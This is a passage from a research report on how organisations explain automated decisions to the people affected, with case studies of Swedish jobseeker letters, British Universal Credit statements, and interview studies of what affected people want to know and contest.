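Finally, the distance formula treats a change as equally hard for everyone. It assigns €12,500 of extra income a distance of 1.25 whether the applicant is a software engineer about to be promoted, a carer who can't work more hours or someone living on a disability pension. The spreads are calculated from other applicants' data and don't reflect the person's own life. As Barocas and colleagues point out, one lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000. If incomes at Bob's bank had a typical spread of only €5,000,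 the extra income would have a distance of 2.5, and the bank would tell him in its letter to stay at his address for five years instead.

The bank could tailor its advice if it knew about Bob's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would be a serious intrusion. Barocas and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox", because an organisation would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. The intrusion would be worse at a welfare office, where claimants can't easily refuse to answer. Offering several suggestions and letting people choose is less invasive, but it doesn't help someone who can't follow any of them.

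### Choosing a harmless explanation

A decision has more true counterfactuals than a letter can list. The bank would have approved Bob if he had earned €12,500 more, if he had lived at his address five years longer, if he hadn't missed a payment, or if he had earned €6,250 more and lived there another two and a half years. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones and finds that nearly all existing programs produce a single type of sufficient reason. Earning more would be sufficient for Bob but isn't necessary, and he can't tell that from the bank's letter.

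The organisation that might face the complaint usually picks the counterfactual. A statement about income is safe for the bank because it sounds reasonable and gives Bob nothing to dispute, whereas he could answer a statement about a missed payment by saying that he never missed one. The bank can avoid that dispute without lying, either by setting the spread for missed payments at 0.5 instead of 1 or by instructing the program to ignore things people can't change. It can easily defend both choices as technical or even considerate.

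Huang and Grote report that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking" and propose requiring the explanation that best helps the person understand why the organisation decided as it did. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough, because a factor can change the outcome without being the main reason. Bob's case supports their reply, because the missed payment matters least of the three factors when measured by typical differences between applicants, yet he would have got the loan without it.

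Barocas and colleagues give another example, in which a lender chooses which outcome to explain. An applicant might qualify for an expensive loan by earning more and for a cheap one by reducing her debts. If the lender describes only the route to the expensive loan, she may conclude that no better rate is available. The explanation would be true, so a rule that requires only faithful explanations would not prevent this. The selection would also be hard to detect from one letter. A regulator could instead review a lender's model and letters across thousands of refusals, and compare how often missed payments decided the outcome with how often the letters mentioned them.

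Factor rankings can be manipulated to hide discrimination. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, report that Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models whose bias LIME and SHAP failed to show. These programs rely on made-up variations of a person's data. Such a model can detect variations that don't look like a real person's data, give harmless answers for them, and still discriminate against real applicants. Aïvodji and colleagues use the word "fairwashing" for related methods that produce a fair-looking explanation of an unfair model. These demonstrations don't establish whether any lender or public authority has used such methods.

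Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model reasons fairly without further assumptions about causes. This matters most for organisations that want to present such explanations as proof of fairness.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Explanations can mislead unintentionally, and can mislead some people more than others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, using four datasets about incomes, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants. On each dataset, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum. They then measured how often the simplified model behind an explanation gave the same answer as the model being explained, and compared the results for men and women or for people of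 different races.

LIME's simplified models agreed with the real ones in more than 85% of cases overall, but agreement could be much lower for some groups. For the neural network trained on data about law students, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, the gap was 6.9 points. For logistic regression it was never more than 2 points, which makes sense because LIME also uses a weighted sum, so the problem would hardly arise for a model like the one at Bob's bank.

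The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. The groups were defined only by sex and race, so we can't tell from the study whether poor people, disabled people or people who don't speak the language well get less accurate explanations. It does show that an organisation can't assume explanations are equally accurate for every group just because they are accurate on average.

SHAP had no gap when it used every factor, because its contributions then add up to the model's output by construction. But Dai and colleagues compared six explanation methods on three datasets and found SHAP among those more prone to differences between groups. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. One of Dai and colleagues' tests slightly alters the factors outside an explanation's top few and checks whether the prediction changes. If it does, the explanation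 left out something important. They also measured how much explanations differ between similar people and how many factors each one contains. Like Balagopalan and colleagues, they found larger differences between groups with complex models.

Balagopalan and colleagues narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but did not eliminate them, by retraining LIME's simplified models with extra weight on the cases those models had got wrong. Making the underlying model fairer also reduced most gaps without removing them.

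Counterfactuals avoid this problem because the organisation can check them on the real model. However, the changes they require can be harder for some groups than for others, as with the young borrowers in Ustun and colleagues' experiment.

The gaps between groups grew for both LIME and SHAP when Balagopalan and colleagues allowed fewer factors in the explanation. A short list is easier for someone who has difficulty reading or little time, but shortening it can make it less accurate for some groups than for others. An organisation that wants to send three reasons instead of fifteen should therefore check the accuracy of the three-reason version separately for each group that will receive it.

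## Decision letters and statements in use: Swedish job support and British benefits

In 2020, Sweden's public employment service began using factor rankings to explain some of its decisions to jobseekers. The decisions concerned Prepare and Match, a programme in which jobseekers choose a provider of guidance or training. In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Berman (2024) compared the wording of the agency's letters with how it made the decisions, using public documents and emails from the agency. He found the letters vague and potentially misleading, and several of their faults were not caused by the complexity of the model.

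### How the Swedish agency decided

The agency had trained a neural network on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years, each describing a jobseeker at one moment. The network used personal details such as age, gender, education and earlier unemployment, as well as figures on unemployment, income, education and citizenship in the person's postal area. It used these to estimate the probabilities of 14 future employment situations. The sum of two of these probabilities was the person's chance of having a permanent, temporary or part-time job within six months.

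A second step combined this chance of finding work with how long the person had been out of work, and sorted jobseekers into three groups: too close to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, and too far away. The agency set the cut-offs partly to meet enrolment targets that depended on its budget, and adjusted them from time to time. Two people with identical records could therefore get different decisions a few months apart.

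A caseworker discussed the programme with the jobseeker and saw the system's recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. The agency told caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases. Caseworkers who wanted to override a refusal had to contact a special working group, which rarely agreed, so some were reluctant to try. Software then generated the reasons for the decision from a template, and caseworkers had instructions not to change them. Jobseekers the agency turned down had the most use for written reasons but got them only if they asked.

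### What jobseekers could learn from the letter

In a letter to a successful applicant, the agency explained its decision in three sentences. It had used statistics to assess how near the person was to the job market. It believed that a supervisor at one of the providers would help them most. It also named four factors that had "primarily" contributed to the assessment, for example unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time.

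Berman shows that each sentence has more than one reading. Being "near" to the job market could refer to geography, the time it will take to find work or the effort required. The second sentence suggests that somebody had considered, or statistics had been used to estimate, what this programme would do for this person, although the model estimated only the chance of a job and took no account of the programme. In the third sentence, "the assessment" could be either of the two judgments before it. Because a caseworker signed the letter, readers might assume that the caseworker also wrote it.

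The letter gave no values for the four factors, so a jobseeker couldn't see how long the agency thought she had been unemployed, or whether her city had counted for or against her. The letter also didn't mention the cut-offs, so someone refused because the agency had moved a cut-off would look for the cause in her own circumstances.

Naming a factor without explaining its effect can be enough when the reader can work out the rest. If a doctor recommends a flu vaccination to an 80-year-old "due to your age", the patient understands why. But Berman also imagines a 45-year-old who has been out of work for a year and whom the agency accepts as moderately near to the job market. Her age and her year without work might each suggest a moderate distance, or one might suggest a short distance and the other a long one. She may guess wrong and still believe she has understood. Caseworkers had similar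 trouble with their longer list of factors, and told researchers that they sometimes couldn't tell what had decided the outcome.

The order of the factors was also misleading. The template always put unemployment duration first, even though the sentence began "In your case". For people who had been unemployed for a long time, further months made less difference to the decision, and the job chance arguably mattered more. LIME, which approximates a model with a simpler one, selected the other three factors and ranked them by their effect on the estimated job chance, which was only one part of the decision.

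As a result, the letter could name a factor that had counted against the decision. Berman's example is a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated job chance of 40%. The system rates him as too near to the job market. If his age lowered his job chance considerably, the letter will list it among the important factors, and he will conclude that being 50 helped to make him too employable for the programme. But his age counted towards getting a place, and he missed out because he had only just lost his job. A more accurate method than LIME would not have prevented this, since even a correct ranking of the factors behind his job chance could be wrong about the decision.

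Because the agency used one template, Berman could establish what was missing from the letters without collecting a large sample. He interviewed no jobseekers. It would take interviews and experiments to find out how many people misread the letters, or cared.

### Letters with facts in them

For comparison, Berman quotes a text about sickness benefit from a writing guide that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency issued in 2005. The text first gives the rule that half compensation requires a person's capacity for work to be reduced by at least half. It then gives the facts: the recipient has worked more than half-time, at 24 hours a week, for over three months (since January). The agency concludes that her ability to work has improved significantly and cuts her compensation to a quarter.

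The recipient can dispute this by showing, for example, that she worked fewer hours than the agency believes, or by providing medical evidence that her condition hasn't improved. She can also infer the counterfactual that the agency would not have drawn this conclusion if she had worked half-time or less. The letter shows that a short text has room for a rule, some facts and a conclusion, but it is a model for officials and doesn't show that the agency's real letters were this good.

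Berman's first rewrite of the employment letter is less useful in this respect. In his version, the agency explains that a statistical tool estimates the person's need for support, that this estimate and the current enrolment criteria place people in one of three groups, and which group the person is in. The caseworker adds "I agree with this assessment", but only if this is true. Berman leaves out the factors because he considers the ranking unreliable. His version is more honest than the original, but it still gives a jobseeker no fact that she could correct.

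His later versions would require changes to the system. If the model included the length of unemployment, the agency could report a single score for need of support, such as 4 out of 10, and say that it currently recommends the programme for scores from 3 to 7. If the model were simple enough to read directly, the agency could add that a long time out of work had added 5 points and a good local job market had subtracted 3. He also suggests letting people ask the system questions, such as what would happen if they moved to Stockholm.

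A simpler model could have been at least as accurate. In the agency's own tests, a weighted sum reached 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the neural network, and a small decision tree combined with six weighted sums reached 74%. These figures assume a fixed number of places. Berman notes that without this limit, the agency could have achieved higher accuracy by accepting everyone, without using a model. The limit on places therefore strongly influenced these decisions, but the jobseekers' letters didn't mention it.

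Simple models don't guarantee good explanations either. Denmark's employment service has used a five-variable decision tree small enough to print as a flowchart. A jobseeker could see from it that being an immigrant from a non-Western country affected her rating, and could object. Poland's service added up scores for the answers to 24 questions, which is even easier to explain, but it kept the scoring secret.

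### The Swedish system since 2023

Berman's analysis covers the system before April 2023, when the employment service introduced a second version of the programme and a new model. The service reported to the government that the new model includes how long a person has been registered as a jobseeker (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2023). This change is close to one of Berman's suggestions and removes the technical reason for treating unemployment duration separately, but it doesn't by itself add values or cut-offs to the letters.

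Under the new instructions, the caseworker decides by an overall judgment of the evidence, whether or not the tool recommends a place. The tool's result is one part of that evidence. This should make it easier to correct a bad recommendation, but explaining the tool is no longer enough to explain the decision, because the jobseeker also needs the caseworker's reasons.

Werket (2025), a trade newsletter, counted 179,334 referrals to the second version of the programme by March 2025. The revised tool was still in use in January 2026, according to Arbetsförmedlingen's *Matchningstjänster* (2026). The old tool had overestimated the job chances of a group of women born abroad, whom the new one rates as too far from the job market. Women's share of new places fell from 47% in 2022 to 44%, and the agency thinks the new tool partly explains this. People rated too far from the job market are supposed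 to get more intensive help instead. A woman in this group may wonder why the agency judges her differently when her circumstances are the same, and she could not learn from a list of factors that the model had changed.

A 2024 evaluation found that the first version of the programme did no more for people's earnings or lasting employment than the agency's own support did for a comparison group. People whom the old tool wrongly turned away may therefore have lost little on average. A jobseeker deciding whether to challenge a refusal would want to know this, but even a perfect explanation of how the model reached its result would not include it.

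### Universal Credit and its fixed rules

Universal Credit is the British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, whether or not they have a job. It combines six older benefits into one monthly payment, and about 5.9 million people received it in 2023. Claimants deal with the Department for Work and Pensions mostly through an online account, which contains monthly payment statements and a "journal" for exchanging messages with officials.

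Software calculates the payment, but it makes no predictions. Mears and Howes (2023), in *You reap what you code*, reconstruct a statement for a couple with two children. Their allowances for living costs, rent, children and childcare add up to £2,939.89. The couple's take-home pay is £4,772.25, of which the first £344 doesn't count, and every further pound reduces the payment by 55 pence:

reduction = 0.55 × (4,772.25 − 344) = £2,435.54

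payment = 2,939.89 − 2,435.54 = £504.35

Anyone who has the rules and the figures can check the payments with a calculator, so machine learning isn't the reason for any difficulty claimants have in understanding them.

Mears and Howes wrote their report for the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that campaigns on poverty and trains benefits advisers. They interviewed claimants and advisers, and used cases that advisers had reported to the charity. These cases are good evidence that a particular mistake happens and of how it affects a family. They can't show how often it happens, because people tend to see an adviser when something has gone wrong, while those who never notice that they are getting too little don't appear in the cases.

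Two government surveys cited in *Computer says 'no!'*, an earlier CPAG report (Howes and Jones, 2019), give a rough idea of how common confusion is. In one, 23% of claimants said the decision on their claim had not been explained clearly or at all. In the other, more than 30% disagreed that their account made clear what they were being paid for. These figures measure how well informed people felt, not how many payments were wrong, and they predate some improvements to the statements.

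### Missing entries and missing reasons

A payment statement lists the allowances a claimant receives, but not those the department has decided, or assumed, that she doesn't qualify for. Howes and Jones describe a mother with two part-time jobs whose payment seemed low, but who could see nothing wrong with her statement. An adviser noticed that the department had left out the allowance for her daughter and the earnings a working parent may keep. These omissions cost her about £400 a month. In another case, a man with terminal cancer and his partner went without £328 a month because they thought the standard allowance was all they could get.

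A claimant can read every line of her statement without noticing that another line is missing. This makes her problem harder than Bob's, because he will recognise that one of the debts isn't his if the bank shows him his file. Mears and Howes recommend listing every possible allowance and exemption, with those that don't apply greyed out, and adding a short summary to keep the statement readable.

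Even the entries on the statement could be hard to check. One example from 2019 listed a tenant's rent as £650 and her housing allowance as £499.84, without explaining the difference. Howes and Jones set out the calculation she should have received. She lives with her daughter, aged 22, and her son, aged 15, so she is entitled to three bedrooms. The local limit for a home of that size is £572, which is £78 less than her rent. The department also expects her adult daughter to contribute £72.16. Like the Swedish sickness-benefit text, this version contains facts that the claimant knows better than the department does, so she could see at once if it was wrong, for example because her daughter had moved out.

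The department has since improved this part of the statement considerably, and claimants can now see more of the reasons their allowance is lower than their rent. It has also added guidance, but some of it is wrong for the people who most need it. The guidance states that tenants under 35 can't get more than the rate for a room in a shared house, although those on certain disability benefits can.

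The letters about overpayments resembled the Swedish ones. In CPAG's reconstruction, the department tells a claimant that it paid her £3,255.20 and should have paid £1,798.14. The reason it gives is "changes to your account for Housing; Children; Take-home pay; Other benefits; and Advances". It gives no values for these five factors, and the claimant has to repay £1,457.06. The department's staff can open a table that explains the change in full, with each allowance before and after the recalculation, month by month, but the department didn't pass this on to her. Regulations for housing benefit, an older benefit, require overpayment notices to show how the authority calculated the amount.

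A similar problem affects people who fail the test of whether they live in Britain and have a suitable right to reside there. The department's letter lists the various residence rights but does not show which ones officials considered or what facts they relied on. One woman living in a refuge was refused benefits because of her immigration status. Nobody had asked the questions that would have shown she qualified as the main carer of a child in education, and she could hardly have learned from the letter that she needed to raise this.

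### Records that change

When the department changes a past decision, the new payment statement replaces the old one in the claimant's account. One claimant, whom Mears and Howes call Timothy, looked up his housing allowance with his adviser, and the statement showed £860. The adviser had a copy of the same statement showing £780, the amount Timothy had received. The only sign of the change was a date in a section that opens when the reader clicks a line about mistakes and appeals.

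To check a demand for repayment, a claimant has to compare the old decision with the new one, which is impossible once the old one has disappeared. The revised statement can also be used as evidence against her. In another case, officials insisted that a claimant had received an allowance for carers because it appeared on the payment screen, and she had to produce bank statements to show that she hadn't. People can request their old records under data protection law, but they first have to realise that the records have changed.

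Claimants also lose access to their old journal when they make a new claim, as officials advise them to do after a refusal. The old journal may contain messages they need for an appeal. The department told CPAG that a new partner should not be able to read information about a previous one. That is a good reason to restrict access to old journals, but a poor reason to lock out the original claimant.

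Asking the department doesn't always help. In 2019, Howes and Jones reported that helpline staff did not always have access to the full calculation. Claimants have a legal right to written reasons, but some who asked for them were told to ring the helpline, and one waited more than two months for an answer. In *Digitalisation and rights in universal credit*, Howes and Mears quote a claimant who had asked several officials to confirm her payment and said, "No human could give me a figure that matched another human's figure".

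### Opacity as a design choice

Mears and Howes conclude that these problems come from design and implementation choices that the department could reverse, in many cases cheaply. The best evidence for this is that staff can already see the table of recalculated amounts. Another sign is that a claimant's old job applications stay visible after a new claim, while the messages disappear. But some repairs would take more work. The department said in September 2022 that showing both versions of a statement would need "complex behind the scenes work", and by June 2023 it had not committed to a date. A parliamentary group on the rule of law discussed CPAG's findings in March 2024 (Bingham Centre, 2024).

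The rules are also complicated, and a better screen can't change that. One mother pays for childcare by the calendar month, but her benefit runs from the 24th of one month to the 23rd of the next. Each payment therefore covers about the last week of one month's invoice and most of the next, and she gave up trying to check the payments. This is a design problem in the policy as well as the website.

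CPAG (2023) also wants the department to publish the system's source code. Few claimants would read it, but it could help experts find places where the program departs from the law, errors that no individual can detect from her own statement.

### What claimants pay for it

For *Universal Credit*, Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) interviewed 44 claimants in Scotland in 2022 and 2023 and stayed in touch with 25 of them for six to twelve months. They recruited participants with help from food banks and community centres, so the group probably includes more people in difficulty than a random sample would. At least 20 had a disability, in some cases dyslexia or a visual impairment. Some participants liked the monthly recalculation, because under the previous tax credit system they had to estimate their earnings and could end the year in debt. But most participants with jobs said they didn't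 understand their payments.

Bennett and colleagues divide the burdens into time, money and distress, and one problem often caused all three. Alex was losing £14.12 a month in deductions and could not find out why, even from a jobcentre adviser. Asking further would have meant a morning of phone calls to people who probably didn't know either. Fiona's employer paid her every four weeks, so now and then two paydays fell in one assessment period and her benefit dropped. She didn't know when this would happen or that she would have to cover her own rent that month. When she asked, officials told her to look at her journal, which was what she didn't understand. She ended up using food banks and owing £600 in rent.

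A clear warning would have allowed Fiona to put money aside, if she had any to spare, but it would not have made her income steadier. Other claimants understood what had gone wrong but could not get it corrected. Tess knew that her employer had failed to report her wages one month and had reported double the next. She contacted her employer, the tax authority and the benefits department, and still could not get her payment recalculated. It was the third time a mistake at work had cut her benefit, and she had to apply for an emergency grant.

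Mears and Howes note that regulations entitle people who dispute their recorded earnings to a decision within 14 days, and that they can appeal it. In practice, officials may send the result as an ordinary journal message that doesn't mention appeals. Bennett and colleagues found that disputes took around two months, while claimants waited for the employer and the tax authority to correct the data.

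Bennett and colleagues recommend a more detailed breakdown of each payment, more contact with staff who can correct mistakes, and a faster process for disputes in which the department accepts claimants' own evidence. The breakdown would have answered Alex's question. Tess needed the other two changes, because the department doesn't accept payslips as proof of earnings.

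## Interviews on what people want to know and to challenge

Berman identified what the Swedish letters omitted without asking jobseekers what they wanted to read. Three other research teams have asked people directly, in interviews in Vienna, in video calls with people who rent out their homes to tourists, and at a workshop with migrants in Berlin. Most of the decisions they discussed were hypothetical, and some participants were much better off than a typical benefit claimant. Participants still asked for much that factor rankings and counterfactual explanations don't contain.

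### Questions about a job predictor and a wristband

For *Information That Matters*, researchers at the University of Vienna let people question them, instead of following the usual procedure of writing an explanation and testing it. They recruited 24 participants with little or no experience of AI, through a job agency and in a housing complex where many retirees live. Twelve discussed an Austrian system, never put into use, for rating jobseekers' chances of finding work. The other twelve discussed a wristband for older people that raises the alarm when the wearer falls. It also records movement, sleep and eating so that a care organisation can monitor the wearer remotely.

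Participants had to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a small referendum. Before voting, they had 30 minutes to ask a researcher anything. For the last 15 minutes, they also had a list of questions that an earlier study had collected from AI developers and designers. The researchers sorted all the participants' questions into four categories and published the result as a catalogue for explaining such systems to lay people.

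| Category | Number of questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System context | 69 | What is the intention of deploying it? Who is responsible for it? |
| System usage | 89 | How is it operated? How can it be misused? |
| Data | 43 | Where do the training data come from? Are they correct and safe? |
| System specifications | 187 | What features does it consider, and why? What mistakes is it likely to make? |

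The high number for specifications is misleading, because many of these questions came up only after participants had seen the list, and some were copied from it word for word. The same is true of most questions about data. But people discussing the job predictor did ask without prompting which personal details it used, how much each one counted and why it was included. Some also asked early about errors and limitations. Nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until they had seen the list, although that is an obvious thing to know before voting. An organisation that answers only the questions people think of themselves would therefore leave out important information.

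The catalogue also mixes the needs of different groups. Nine of the 24 participants were professionals who might use such a system at work: six job counsellors, two care workers and a doctor. Questions about how the job predictor was developed came mainly from counsellors, who compared it with software projects they knew. One jobseeker wanted to see the results of any analysis and asked whether there was a right of appeal. The published counts don't separate the two groups, so we can't tell from them what jobseekers asked about most.

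### Purpose, operation and confidence

The researchers report that people who saw high risks in a system tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while people who saw low risks asked how it worked in practice. For example, one counsellor asked what society would gain from the job predictor, and a care worker asked whether people could shower with the wristband on.

However, this finding comes from comparing two systems that differ in more than risk. All but one of the 31 questions about practical operation concerned the wristband. People ask how to charge a wristband because they would have to charge it, whereas a jobseeker would never operate the job predictor. The researchers suspect that participants asked about intentions because they associated the predictor with the job agency, which they viewed critically. This is plausible and fits the votes, as eleven of twelve people accepted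 the wristband but only five of the eleven who voted on the predictor accepted it. A study would have to compare worried and unworried people discussing the same system to separate the effect of risk from that of the type of system.

Questions about intentions are also hard to answer well. The researchers point out that an institution may not disclose its real reasons, and that anyone explaining them must choose how to present the values involved.

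After the questions, nine people felt more confident about their vote, but only four thought they understood the system better, and six thought they understood it less well. One jobseeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." That may be progress, because this person had learned something about the limits of their knowledge. The researchers relied on people's own ratings and didn't test what anyone knew. One retiree who claimed a good understanding at the start attributed it to television programmes about AI watched on sleepless nights.

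Some participants sensed that they were missing something but could not say what. Huang and Grote compare this to seeing a doctor about an unexplained headache without knowing what to mention. Other participants wanted to rely on someone else's judgment, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" One jobseeker saw little point in understanding the system because it served the agency's interests anyway.

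### When jobseekers got the answers on paper

The catalogue records what people ask, but not whether the answers help them. For *Better Together?* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues wrote 36 short answers about the same job predictor, nine for each of the four categories, and printed each on its own sheet. Of the 43 participants, 31 worked in eight groups and 12 worked alone. Everyone started with four basic sheets and could ask for the others.

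Participants asked most often for sheets about context, and valued learning about the political background and that jobseekers could not contest decisions. They also considered the list of features and weights central. One group of job counsellors and trainers was struck by a sheet comparing two invented jobseekers. Schifteh, who had a degree and was looking for work in IT, had a predicted 30% chance of employment. Martin, who had only compulsory schooling and worked as a cleaner, had 52%. One counsellor noticed that Schifteh had lost points for the district she lived in. A factor ranking could also have shown this deduction, but the comparison with Martin made it look wrong.

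Schmude and colleagues then asked four multiple-choice questions about Harald, another invented jobseeker, including whether he could correct his data and whether he could appeal. Nine of the twelve people who worked alone answered at least three correctly. But eleven of the twelve had been to university, compared with about half of those who worked in groups, so working alone may not be the reason they did better.

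The two groups made up of current and former jobseekers did worst. None of their eight members got more than two answers right, and their average was 1.6, about what random guessing would produce (1.7). These groups also gave up most often. One member said "I'm too stupid for that", and another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which every word makes sense but the whole does not. The sample was very small, and group members influenced one another's answers. Still, the material didn't work for the people the system would have judged, even though the researchers had organised it around lay people's own questions.

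### Hosts accused of letting illegally

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked people to imagine that an authority had already accused them. The study used a system that Amsterdam designed to investigate illegal holiday rentals. When a neighbour or rental platform reports an address, a model uses data on the residents, the building and earlier cases to estimate the probability of an illegal rental. An official then decides whether to investigate. The city proposed the system in 2019 but had not put it into use by January 2024.

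In the summer of 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. They showed each host a mock letter from their own city's housing department, which accused them of renting out their home illegally, threatened a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The hosts then read an information sheet about the system, which included an invented SHAP-style ranking of factors. The street ranked first with a value of +3.87, followed by whether the report was anonymous (+2.5) and the description of the property (+0.95).

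All the hosts first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they couldn't learn this from the ranking. One asked for reasons instead of numbers, saying, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." The complaint is fair, because a home's street might be a reason to inspect it but isn't evidence that the owner broke a rule. Many hosts also wanted to read the policy they had supposedly violated.

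The hosts' objections depended on what they imagined had happened. Hosts who had broken the rules would accept the warning if the city showed them proof, and hosts with a licence could show their licence. Some questioned the system itself only when they imagined that they had not rented out their home at all. They would then have no document to show, because it is hard to prove that no tourists stayed.

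What hosts wanted to know and challenge also depended on how much they knew about AI. Hosts who knew little would dispute whether the decision was correct, whether the city had proof, whether its policy was appropriate and whether it could legally use AI for this purpose. They were mostly uninterested in how the model worked because they didn't know what they would do with the information. Hosts who knew more would also look for bias and privacy problems in the data. Those with experience in AI fairness would also challenge the weights or how the developers had built the model. Only two of the 21 people interviewed worked on AI fairness, so there is very little evidence for this last difference.

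Yurrita and colleagues group the hosts' other requests into three kinds of support:

- **Help in making sense of the decision.** Hosts wanted to talk to the officials responsible, and some would consult a lawyer or an AI expert. Almost all wanted a short, simple account of their own case. One suggested putting further details at the end for anyone who wanted them.
- **Help in contesting it.** They generally preferred a human reviewer who would listen and could deal with unclear cases. Many also wanted an independent person with legal and technical knowledge to mediate. Challenging the system itself seemed more realistic to them as a group, because people it had wrongly flagged could compare cases and attract the attention of the media.
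- **Officials who take responsibility.** Hosts thought it unfair that they should have to correct the system's mistakes. One wanted city employees to challenge the result before sending a letter, and a few wanted compensation for their time. Another said that the city should answer for errors even if an outside company had built the system.

These hosts are a poor guide to vulnerable groups. They had homes to rent out, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. They could weigh the cost of legal advice against the size of the fine, a choice that a claimant without savings doesn't have. Nine, however, had rentals outside their country of origin, which can make dealing with officials harder. People with less money and education would probably need at least as much help, but that is an inference from the interviews.

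The setting may also have made the hosts more critical than they would be in real life. A few said they wouldn't have read the information sheet if the interview hadn't required it, and some raised concerns about the system only after reading it.

### What migrant jobseekers wanted

Scott, Wang and colleagues came closer to the people most affected in *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*. They first held an online workshop in May 2021 for academics, system developers, public officials and civil society organisations. Participants compared the Austrian job predictor with the Dutch Work Profiler, which estimates people's chances of finding work within a year and selects who automatically gets an appointment with a counsellor. The researchers concluded that the discussion lacked jobseekers' perspective.

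The researchers therefore held a second workshop in Berlin in October 2021 with 13 unemployed migrants, most of whom had refugee status. In small groups, the participants discussed their experience of the German employment service and sketched the online services they wanted on large printouts of its website. They also reviewed a translated version of the Work Profiler and took the role of consultants arguing for new services.

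Much of what participants wanted was unrelated to software. They valued counsellors who treated them with respect and took time to get to know them. One woman said she was made to wait outside the door during an appointment. Participants asked for simpler German or other languages on the website, and praised the help of interpreters. They also wanted guidance that took account of their education, and one criticized the service for offering her supermarket jobs although she had a university degree. Another doubted that a computer could judge the personality that gets someone hired for a service job.

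Most participants accepted profiling as long as it helped them find their way in the job market and didn't deny them support. But most assumed the results would resemble those of the psychological and skills tests they had taken before. The Austrian system would have influenced who received support, so their approval doesn't extend to it. Their assumption shows why people need to know a system's purpose, since a jobseeker who mistakes a score for career advice has no reason to challenge it. One participant warned against using such a tool to put people under more pressure.

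They also disagreed about the effect of a low score. One thought it might make them stop trying, while another expected to learn from it and improve. Several cared more about how a counsellor would talk to them about the result than about the result itself.

Scott and colleagues recommend that such tools give jobseekers detailed information instead of deciding who gets support. They also want people to be able to contest the output and to recognise when the service treats them arbitrarily. These are the researchers' own proposals, and participants said little about appeals in the reported comments. The employment service was paying for all the participants to take an 18-month course, so they had already received something valuable from it. Someone who had been refused a course might have talked more about appeals. The participants also spoke German at an upper-intermediate level or better,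 which left out recent arrivals who probably have the most trouble with official letters.

### Requests that recur

The three studies asked different things, so the comparison can only be rough:

| Request | Vienna interviews | Rental hosts | Berlin jobseekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data the system uses | Personal details used, data sources, privacy | Mainly from hosts who knew more about AI | Doubts that data can capture a whole person |
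| What the system is for | Reasons for introducing it, benefit to society | The policy behind the decision | Guidance, not denial of support |
| Who is responsible | Four questions | A major concern | Not reported as a request |
| How to object | Correction of errors, right of appeal | Human reviewer, independent help, joint action | Not reported as a request |

Purpose comes up in all three studies, though in different forms. Responsibility was a minor topic in Vienna and a major one among the hosts, probably because the tasks differed. People voting on a system in general have no mistake to blame on anyone, whereas the hosts had just read an accusation. For the same reason, the hosts asked "why me?" and the Vienna participants mostly didn't. A blank cell in the table is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about that topic.

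Other requests were specific to one setting. People discussing the wristband needed to know whether it was waterproof, and the hosts needed proof of a violation. The migrants wanted interpreters, but that request would apply to any service whose users speak other languages.

The studies involved 58 people, not counting the follow-up in Vienna. That is enough to discover requests that designers had overlooked, but not to estimate how common those requests are among claimants or loan applicants.

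The name of an office can also be an incomplete answer to the question of who is responsible. Scott and colleagues cite official statistics showing that employment service staff in Poland accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. A jobseeker told only that a counsellor had made the final decision would have been badly misled about how it was made.

### What rankings and counterfactuals would have answered

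A ranking of factors covers only part of what people ask about data, because it leaves out where the data came from, whether they are correct and why the authority considers them relevant. In Vienna, 31 questions, fewer than a tenth of the total, were about the features a system uses. This share would probably be higher if participants had received decisions about themselves. But the hosts had an imagined decision with a ranking, and they still asked for the reasons.

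A label in a ranking can be accurate and still hide what people need to know. One counsellor in Vienna asked what "regional labor market" meant in the job predictor. The researcher explained that it described how many jobs were available but also stood in for where a person lived, and the counsellor called this discriminatory.

A host could have learned from a counterfactual that the system would not have flagged the same home on another street. That is easier to understand than "+3.87" and might support a complaint about how the city treats certain neighbourhoods, but it would not show whether tourists had stayed in the home. For the jobseekers in Berlin, a counterfactual might identify a qualification that would raise their score, which is closer to the guidance they wanted. They would still need to discuss with a counsellor whether the training suited them and would lead to a real job.

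Huang and Grote argue that people contesting a decision need information, but not necessarily an explanation. It could be, for example, how uncertain a model is about a particular case. One host asked whether the city was saying that the rental was illegal or only probably illegal. If the letter had included the probability and whether anyone had inspected the home, the host would have known whether to ask for evidence.

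Most of the other recurring requests can be answered without a new calculation for each person. An authority could write down once why it uses a system, where the data come from, who is responsible and how to object, and include this text with every decision. The text could also include the justifications that Kolářová and Schmude propose. But the jobseekers in the follow-up study had much of this information on paper and still did no better than chance on questions about Harald's case. An authority would therefore have to test its text with the people who will receive it and offer them someone to ask.

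## Controlled experiments on understanding, fairness and acceptance

The jobseekers and hosts in the interviews could say what they wanted to know, but not how a particular explanation would help them. Researchers can test this in experiments by giving similar people different explanations, or none, and comparing the results. Most experiments on decision subjects have measured how fair a refusal seems to people or how readily they accept it. These are poor measures of whether an explanation would help Bob, who might find the bank's letter fair and still not know that the bank had attributed another man's debt to him.

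### How fair a refusal seems

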